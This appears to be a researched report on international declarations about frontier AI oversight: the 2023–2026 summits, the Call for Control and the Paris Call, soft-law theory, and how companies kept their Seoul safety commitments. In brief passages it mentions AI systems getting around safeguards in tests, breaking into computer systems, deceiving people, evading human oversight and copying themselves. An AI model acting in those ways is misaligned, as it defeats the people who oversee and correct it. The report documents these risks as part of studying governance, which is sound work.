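# International declarations on the oversight of frontier AI: what they ask for, who signs them, and how they relate to law and to US-China competition

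## What these declarations are and what force they have

Since 2023 governments and AI companies have published a series of texts on how the world should govern the most capable AI systems. The texts have various names (declaration, call, statement, accord), but all are declarations in the sense that they set out aims or promises by states, companies or both without creating legal obligations. In September 2026, for example, more than twenty political leaders called on the members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The institution would set standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene states when models reach certain levels of ability. The signatories have no legal obligation to create, fund or join it, or to raise the matter again.

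### Frontier models and the risks the signatories name

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one trained system can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude do. The frontier moves quickly, and different texts define it differently or not at all. The Call for Control leaves the term undefined, as does the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Omitting a definition makes a declaration easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to hold anyone to what it says. Legislators usually have to define the term, because a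 company must know whether a law covers its model. They often use a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training.

The Paris signatories name two groups of risks. The first is misuse, above all for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The worry is that a model could help a few people do what used to take a trained team. The second group comes from the models themselves, as they act with less supervision or pursue aims their developers did not intend. The most extreme of these risks is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system. The Call for Control does not mention weapons. It cites past incidents, such as AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests and breaking into real computer systems.

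### From political statement to treaty

Governments have several kinds of instrument for dealing with such risks, and the main difference between them is what happens when somebody breaks one.

| Instrument | What it is | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Political statement | Leaders state a view or call on others to act | Criticism; often there is no promise to break |
| Voluntary commitment | A government or company promises to do something itself | Damage to reputation; other signatories may stop cooperating |
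| Technical standard | Experts settle on a method, for instance for testing a model | Loss of a certificate or customer; penalties only where a law or contract requires the standard |
| Statute or regulation | A legislature or regulator imposes duties within its jurisdiction | Fines, court orders, a ban on sale |
| Treaty | States accept legal duties towards each other | Legal claims and lawful countermeasures; a tribunal, if the parties have accepted one |

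Statutes, regulations and treaties are binding, but enforcement between states is weaker than "binding" suggests. The World Trade Organization has one of the strongest enforcement systems, yet nobody can force a state that loses a case there to change its law. If the state ignores the ruling, the winner gets permission to withdraw trade concessions of equal value.

Michel Virally, a French international lawyer, distinguished between the first two rows in conclusions printed in the Institut de Droit International's *International Texts of Legal Import in the Mutual Relations of their Authors* (1983). A mere declaration of intent expresses what the states making it think at the time. It has no legal weight unless estoppel applies, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a position on which another has relied. A "purely political commitment" goes further. If one state breaks it, Virally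 argued, the injured state may use any means that international law does not prohibit to end the harm or make up for it, and the state that made the promise remains under a general duty of good faith. The Institut, a learned society, printed these conclusions for information but did not adopt them, noting how far its members disagreed. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that in 2026 members of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, were still wary of applying estoppel and good faith to non-binding agreements.

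Under draft conclusions that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026, whether a document is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. Its title does not settle the question. An express statement that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, as Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explained for the drafting committee, though other clauses can contradict it. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call contains such a statement, so a lawyer would have to look at the wording, the circumstances and how the signatories behaved afterwards. Vagueness would prove little, since imprecision is "not unknown in treaties of unquestioned legal force", as *Twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements* notes. Both texts lack any clause on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes, which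 is stronger evidence that they are not binding.

In a 2025 United Nations report, the Commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, found no general support for extending its work to agreements with anyone other than states and international organizations. The draft conclusions therefore only partly fit the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed. The legal force of a company's promise depends mostly on national rules, such as those against misleading customers or investors.

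### What a signature does, and whose it is

After signing a treaty, a state usually still has to ratify it, which means formally accepting its legal duties, often after a vote in parliament. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, discuss SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty limiting nuclear arms that was never ratified. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not ratify it either. Both countries nevertheless kept to the treaty's rules for several years, each on condition that the other did.

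States sign a declaration but do not ratify it. SALT II, which was signed but never ratified, shows that rivals can follow rules that do not legally bind them. But conditions favoured compliance, because the negotiators had written precise limits for a treaty they meant to be binding, and each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite.

The signatory's office also matters, though more in politics than in law. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can all commit a country to a treaty without showing special authority. But prime ministers, unlike most foreign ministers, can usually direct the ministries that would write AI rules. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined the Call for Control through their foreign ministers, though the Emirati minister is also deputy prime minister. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von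 der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws but cannot pass them alone.

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count, because the list stayed open after the launch. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports 22 leaders, including von der Leyen, from 20 countries at the launch on 21 September. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission.

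Chief executives decide what their companies train and release, which no foreign minister does. Their signatures may therefore matter most on a promise to test a model before release, even though each chief executive can speak for only one company, and a successor or the board can reverse the policy.

### Reading the verbs and qualifiers

The quickest way to judge a declaration is to look at each verb and see who is supposed to act. The main verb in the Call for Control is "call for", and the action is left to companies, governments and UN member states. The leaders who signed it make a strong demand for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", meaning tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, but they promise almost nothing themselves. No company signed, and no leader promised a law to make the tests mandatory.

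The Paris Call uses a wider range of verbs, of which "commit" is the strongest. Developers, the companies that train frontier models, commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and an outsider could later check whether they had done so. The signatories also "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. "Agree" is a surprising choice because government lawyers often avoid it, along with "shall" and "undertake", in texts they don't want mistaken for treaties.

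"Recognize" and "acknowledge" are weaker. Policy makers recognize the need for legal frameworks that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, but this is an opinion about the law, not a promise to change it. "Explore" is weaker still. On sharing information about serious incidents, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They could fulfill this by meeting once and concluding that a mechanism would not help.

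Qualifiers can undo a strongly worded commitment. The Paris developers commit to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the company decides. A company that already lets outsiders test its models can carry on as before, and one that does not can argue that its existing practice is the benchmark.

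A firm promise can also depend on standards that do not exist yet. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized, so the commitment requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither. If the authorities do act, it becomes one of the most demanding commitments in the text.

### Why states choose texts that do not bind them

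International lawyers call such texts soft law, a term many of them use for commitments that are not legally binding. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal instead treat hardness as a matter of degree, and Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt their definition in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. The definition has three dimensions: obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the text states what they must do), and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply the rules). Hard law is strong on all three, and law that is weaker on any of them is soft to some degree, so even a binding treaty is partly soft if its terms are vague. By this definition the Call for Control is soft on all three dimensions, although the institution its signatories want would add delegation. The Paris Call is more precise in places but no stronger on obligation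 or delegation.

Not everyone accepts that legal force comes in degrees. The French jurist Prosper Weil wrote of non-binding obligations that "they are simply not law at all", and feared that blurring the line would destabilize the international legal system. Jan Klabbers argued that law cannot be more or less binding, and later that soft instruments can act as a smokescreen for administrative power. Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope made a different objection, that formal scales obscure how norms change behaviour. Shaffer and Pollack reply that the answer depends on when one asks. A judge must decide whether a finished text binds, but negotiators can choose how binding to make a text they are still writing. This seems right for the AI declarations, which would all give a court little to enforce but differ a good deal in what their signatories can later be criticised for.

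Governments choose soft law mostly for practical reasons. A declaration needs no ratification, so governments can finish one quickly; the Paris Call came seven weeks after the Call for Control. Joining is easy, which helps when many countries with different interests are involved, and each government stays free to make its own decisions on matters close to national security. Governments may also accept more ambitious wording when they don't have to fear a lawsuit. Companies can sign declarations too, whereas ordinary treaties are between states and international organizations. This matters because private companies build most frontier models.

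Uncertainty is another reason states choose soft law, and for AI perhaps the best one. Nobody can be confident that a test written this year will suit next year's models. Guzman and Meyer argue that states prefer soft law when they doubt today's rules will still be desirable later, because a state can depart from an outdated rule, and push the others to update it, more easily than under a treaty.

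Non-binding declarations are less credible than treaties because a state that breaks a binding promise suffers more retaliation and more damage to its reputation. Guzman and Meyer add that these penalties are wasteful, since the punished state usually loses more than others gain. States should therefore choose non-binding texts, or soft law, when the extra losses from punishing breaches of a treaty outweigh the benefit of having fewer breaches. As an invented example, suppose a breach does 10 units of harm. Under a soft-law text, the chance of a breach is 30% and punishing it wastes 1 unit, so the expected loss is 3.3 units. Under a treaty, the chance falls to 20% but punishment wastes 8 units, so the expected loss is 3.6 and the soft-law text is slightly better. If a breach does 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 30.3 under the soft-law text and 21.6 under the treaty, so the treaty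 is clearly better.

If the harms are as grave as the signatories fear, this argument supports binding rules rather than declarations. So does the finding in the literature that states tend to turn to hard law where cheating is tempting and would do serious damage. Fast technical change, however, is a reason to prefer non-binding rules. A possible answer is to bind states to a procedure, such as testing, and leave the details to standards that experts can revise, but a declaration cannot bind states.

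The fact that signatories have kept to a declaration is weak evidence that it changed their behaviour. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule caused the behaviour. A company that promises to do what it already does can comply fully without changing anything.

Governments can also use soft law against each other. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law leads to hard law or fills in its details, as much of the literature describes, mainly where powerful states agree. Where they disagree, each promotes texts in the forum that suits it, sometimes to weaken rules it dislikes, as the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified food. Talks meant for sharing information and persuasion then turn into hard bargaining. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories of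 the Call for Control or the Paris Call, so an increase in declarations need not mean that governments agree more.

### The main declarations

- **November 2023:** the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain.
- **March and July 2024:** two resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the first led by the United States and the second by China. States adopt resolutions rather than sign them.
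- **May 2024:** the Seoul Declaration by governments and, alongside it, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies.
- **February 2025:** the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, which is separate from the later Paris Call.
- **August 2025:** a General Assembly resolution setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.
- **February 2026:** the declaration of the New Delhi summit.
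- **21 September 2026:** the Call for Control, launched by Norway and Finland.
- **29 September 2026:** the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, between President Trump and six companies.
- **9 November 2026:** the Paris Call.

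## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India chaired the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Support for the declarations grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. But the later declarations focused less on the severe risks that had prompted the first summit, and the word "risk" does not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

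| Text | Countries | United States | China | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
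| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Press reports often give other numbers, partly because the hosts changed their lists. The French presidency's first English release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice, so the true figure was 57. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia. The English list includes UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face, which the French one omits. For New Delhi, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and 91 three days later. The list from India's Ministry of External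 Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, two of which are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bletchley's total rose to 29 countries when New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### Bletchley: a strong warning and a modest agenda

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government as host, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some specialised systems that could do harm. This description stays current as the technology advances, but it is too loose for a statute.

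The countries saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They also named "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that a model might do something other than what people intended. The United States and China both accepted this language, which is the best argument for calling Bletchley a diplomatic success.

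The countries' requests were mild by comparison. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies at home to deal with them, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. On transparency, they only encouraged "context-appropriate" openness about plans to measure and reduce dangerous abilities. The only date they set themselves was for meeting again, in 2024.

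A smaller group dealt with testing in a separate text on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries, the EU and the leaders of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China and India were not in the group. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. So within the wider group that agreed on the danger at Bletchley, there was already a smaller one, made up of the United States and its partners, that discussed testing with the companies.

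### Seoul: the attempt to define severe risk

Leaders of ten countries, the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore, signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The text is less specific than the small number of signatories might suggest. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" but did not name any dangerous abilities. They took note of the safety promises that companies made at the same summit. Their most practical step was to back government AI safety institutes and annex a plan for linking them.

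Ministers from 27 countries, this time including India, signed a much more detailed statement the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement with the leaders' texts.

The ministers described two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. One was helping non-state groups to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies and modifies itself without a person's approval. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe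 unless somebody reduced them. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

This text comes closer than any other from the four summits to something a regulator could use. A threshold replaces a general worry with a question that testing can help answer, such as whether a model gives meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and it shows developers when extra safeguards are due. But the ministers promised only to work on proposals. They also recognized their role in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out models that companies use only internally, even though those could also evade human oversight.

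### Paris: access, energy and work

The name of the Seoul meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, had already left out "safety", and France called its own the AI Action Summit. The statement has six priorities: making AI accessible to reduce digital divides; keeping it open, inclusive, ethical and safe; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering its effects on work; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI in the public interest. The participants also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

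The signatories cover safety in one short paragraph. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose by then are missing, with no explanation or new date.

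Investment was part of the reason for the new agenda. France wanted the summit to attract money to its AI sector and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The US government gave no reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal newspaper, so the usual explanation rests on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In a recording that Shivaram (2025) broadcast on NPR, Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and that he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes his warning that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". President Macron replied that AI needed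 rules to move forward.

The speech explains the refusal less well than it seems to, because the Paris statement contains very little about safety and calls for no particular regulation, and much of it is about opportunity. CSIS reports that the United States had a more specific objection, to the language on multilateralism and inclusivity. Consistent with this, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration does not contain the words "multilateral" or "inclusive", and its signatories promise to respect national sovereignty.

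The British government, by contrast, objected that the declaration did too little. A spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the text but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word when writing to a member of the House of Lords that July, and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States.

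Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement is accurate about the text but less convincing as the reason for staying out. The statement does not mention national security, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in it that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. In 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer than the Paris statement about governance and no clearer about national security. If those gaps were enough to keep Britain out in 2025, they should have been enough a year later. The simplest explanation is that relations with Washington influenced both decisions, but there is no direct evidence of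 this.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

India's meeting, the AI Impact Summit, was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It was stronger on investment, which Nolan's headline put at $200 billion, than on binding commitments. The New Delhi Declaration covers seven subjects: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. On most of them, the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a new initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy.

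All of these initiatives are optional, and the text makes that plain by using the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Companies also made voluntary commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), including one to gather evidence on how people use AI in practice. That evidence is useful for economic policy, but it does not address what a model could do for someone trying to build a weapon.

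Even so, the endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

### What the wider membership cost

The texts with the fewest and the most signatories show part of the trade-off. In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU recognized the "particular responsibility" of organizations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and supported public institutes to study and test it. In New Delhi, 90 countries recognized "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The New Delhi text does not use the word "frontier" or suggest that companies developing frontier AI have a special duty.

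One phrase seems to have survived from the first summit to the fourth, but the wording around it weakened. At Bletchley the countries affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, when AI systems had become far more capable, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

Adding signatories does not necessarily weaken a text. The ten leaders in Seoul said less about specific dangers than the 27 ministers did a day later. All 28 countries at Bletchley, including China, accepted the word "catastrophic", and India signed the ministers' passage on weapons and evasion of oversight before chairing two summits whose texts left these dangers out. The more important changes between Seoul and Paris were in who set the agenda and who governed in Washington. The Biden administration had supported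 the safety agenda, but the Trump administration, in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened, did not. The hosts wanted investment and wider access to AI.

The wish to secure both China's and the United States' endorsement cannot by itself explain the weakness of the New Delhi wording, because both had accepted much stronger wording in 2023. The need for broad support probably does set some limit, since a text that Russia, Iran, the United States and China can all endorse is unlikely to include much about inspecting one another's laboratories.

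### The institutes and their network

The summits' most durable results came from smaller groups than those that signed the wider declarations. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched what ministers told the UK Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body to test models and research their safety. The United States announced its own at the same time, and several other countries followed. Governments with such institutes have staff who can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of what it can do.

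In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders stated their "shared ambition to develop an international network" of these bodies. They suggested that members might share information about models' abilities and risks, monitor incidents and create tests together. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list matches the Seoul leaders' group, except that it adds Kenya and omits Germany and Italy. China was not a member. Several institutes at a time have since tested the same models in joint exercises, partly to learn how much the results depend on the method or the language of the test. An international rule on pre-deployment testing would need this work, because countries would dispute the test if a model passed in one and failed in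 another.

In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

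The renamed institutes changed their emphasis but largely continued their work. The British institute said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the American centre kept evaluating models for similar dangers. The summit declarations had stopped mentioning these subjects, among others. The institutes' weakness is their limited authority. Both have tested companies' models by agreement with the developers, and neither the Seoul annex nor the network gives an institute the right to see a model or to stop its release.

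### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley also led to a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI. This became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it.

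An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to work together on future reports. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit opened.

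The report has therefore outlasted the agenda that produced it. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. In Paris the signatories backed a separate scientific panel at the United Nations, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Governments now have two international sources of scientific advice on AI, and their subjects overlap. The summit report focuses more narrowly on general-purpose AI, while the UN panel has a mandate from all member states. In New Delhi the signatories also took note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is meant to help researchers use AI in their own fields and is unrelated to the safety institutes, despite the similar name.

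### Did the series lose its purpose?

Critics of the later summits object to different things. Some regret the loss of focus on safety. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, told the BBC that by refusing to sign in Paris, Britain risked its credibility as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomes the move from the "AI safety" framing to a broader agenda. It faults the summit for doing too little about global governance because, in its view, governments failed to back that agenda with any real cooperation.

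There is a good case for the wider membership. Most countries will never train a frontier model but will use such models and suffer if something goes wrong. A small club of rich countries would also struggle to persuade the others that its rules were fair. The interest in access dates back to Bletchley, where the countries spoke of digital divides and of helping developing countries build their AI abilities. They also resolved to "broaden" their cooperation to include more countries, and New Delhi did that on a scale few would have predicted in 2023.

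But the cooperation that the Bletchley signatories resolved to broaden was specifically about the risks of frontier AI, and that focus was lost as more countries joined. A government that endorsed the New Delhi text has not agreed that these risks are severe, let alone that anyone should test for them. Its endorsement may make the next talks easier, since regular attendance has some value, but it provides very little basis for talks about dangerous models.

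The governments most worried about such models seem to have reached a similar view. Norway and Finland both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Seven months later, they launched the Call for Control outside the summit series. It demanded mandatory testing and had far fewer countries on its list. Only nine governments backed the Paris Call that followed in November.

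## The safety promises companies made in Seoul, and whether they kept them

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. They promised to publish their rules for handling severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Because the promise had a deadline and required publication, there is a better record of whether companies kept it than there is for most declarations. By March 2025 most of the large American developers had published rules, but these were often vague. Several companies have since weakened the most important rule, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

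### What the companies promised

The main promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in a database of AI policies. It has eight items, under which the companies will:

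- **I.** assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- **II.** set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain them with examples, and monitor how close a model is;
- **III.** say how they will keep risks within the thresholds;
- **IV.** set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all if they cannot bring the risk back down;
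- **V.** keep investing in their ability to do all this;
- **VI.** assign people and money to it;
- **VII.** report publicly on how they carry it out, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
- **VIII.** explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking their work.

Items II and IV matter most. Together they commit a company to naming in advance a risk it will not accept, and to giving up the model if no safeguard is good enough. Ministers at the same summit promised only to work on proposals for thresholds, so on this point the companies went further than the governments.

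But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company could technically keep the promise by choosing a threshold that no model would ever reach. The main protection against this is a sentence in the definitions: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Another clause allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they explain the changes publicly. This is reasonable when the science of testing is young, but a company could also use it to argue for dropping even the promise to halt, which is in paragraph IV.

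In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers,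 have not signed, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the frameworks. A month after the deadline, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published ones. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from later signatories, Nvidia and Magic. xAI's was only a draft.

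According to the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies. IBM had summarized its existing practices but set out no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. More than a year later, Z.ai still had not published a framework, and independent reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

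A company can publish a framework that leaves out what it promised to include. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, but not in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Leaving them out does not necessarily break the Seoul commitments, which also allow thresholds based on other things, such as estimates of risk. But thresholds based on what a model can do are the easiest for outsiders to test.

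### How independent graders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%, which suggests that the low scores are due in good part to what companies chose to promise, and not only to the immaturity of the field.

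The frameworks did badly on the points that matter most for the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, the risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most also avoided a firm commitment to pause development by using phrases like "may consider". The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

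But the percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul text. Some criteria, such as having an internal audit or an executive risk officer, go beyond what the companies promised. The graders also scored the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a score could overstate or understate how careful a company is in practice. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

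The study's comparison of successive versions of the companies' safety policies is harder to dismiss. In February 2025 xAI committed to let outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The final version also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither company clearly justified these changes. If so, both fell short of the Seoul clause that lets companies change their approaches only if they give their reasons publicly.

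The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered the evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

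These letter grades depend heavily on judgment. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace how a company got its grade. Some of the reviewers also campaign for regulation. The framework grades can mislead readers about whether companies kept their Seoul promises. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published framework, got a D-, only slightly below the D for xAI, which has one. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China.

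### How the same companies did on earlier promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, among them Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and to report publicly on what their models can do. In Seoul the signatories reaffirmed most of these practices.

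*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions and evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

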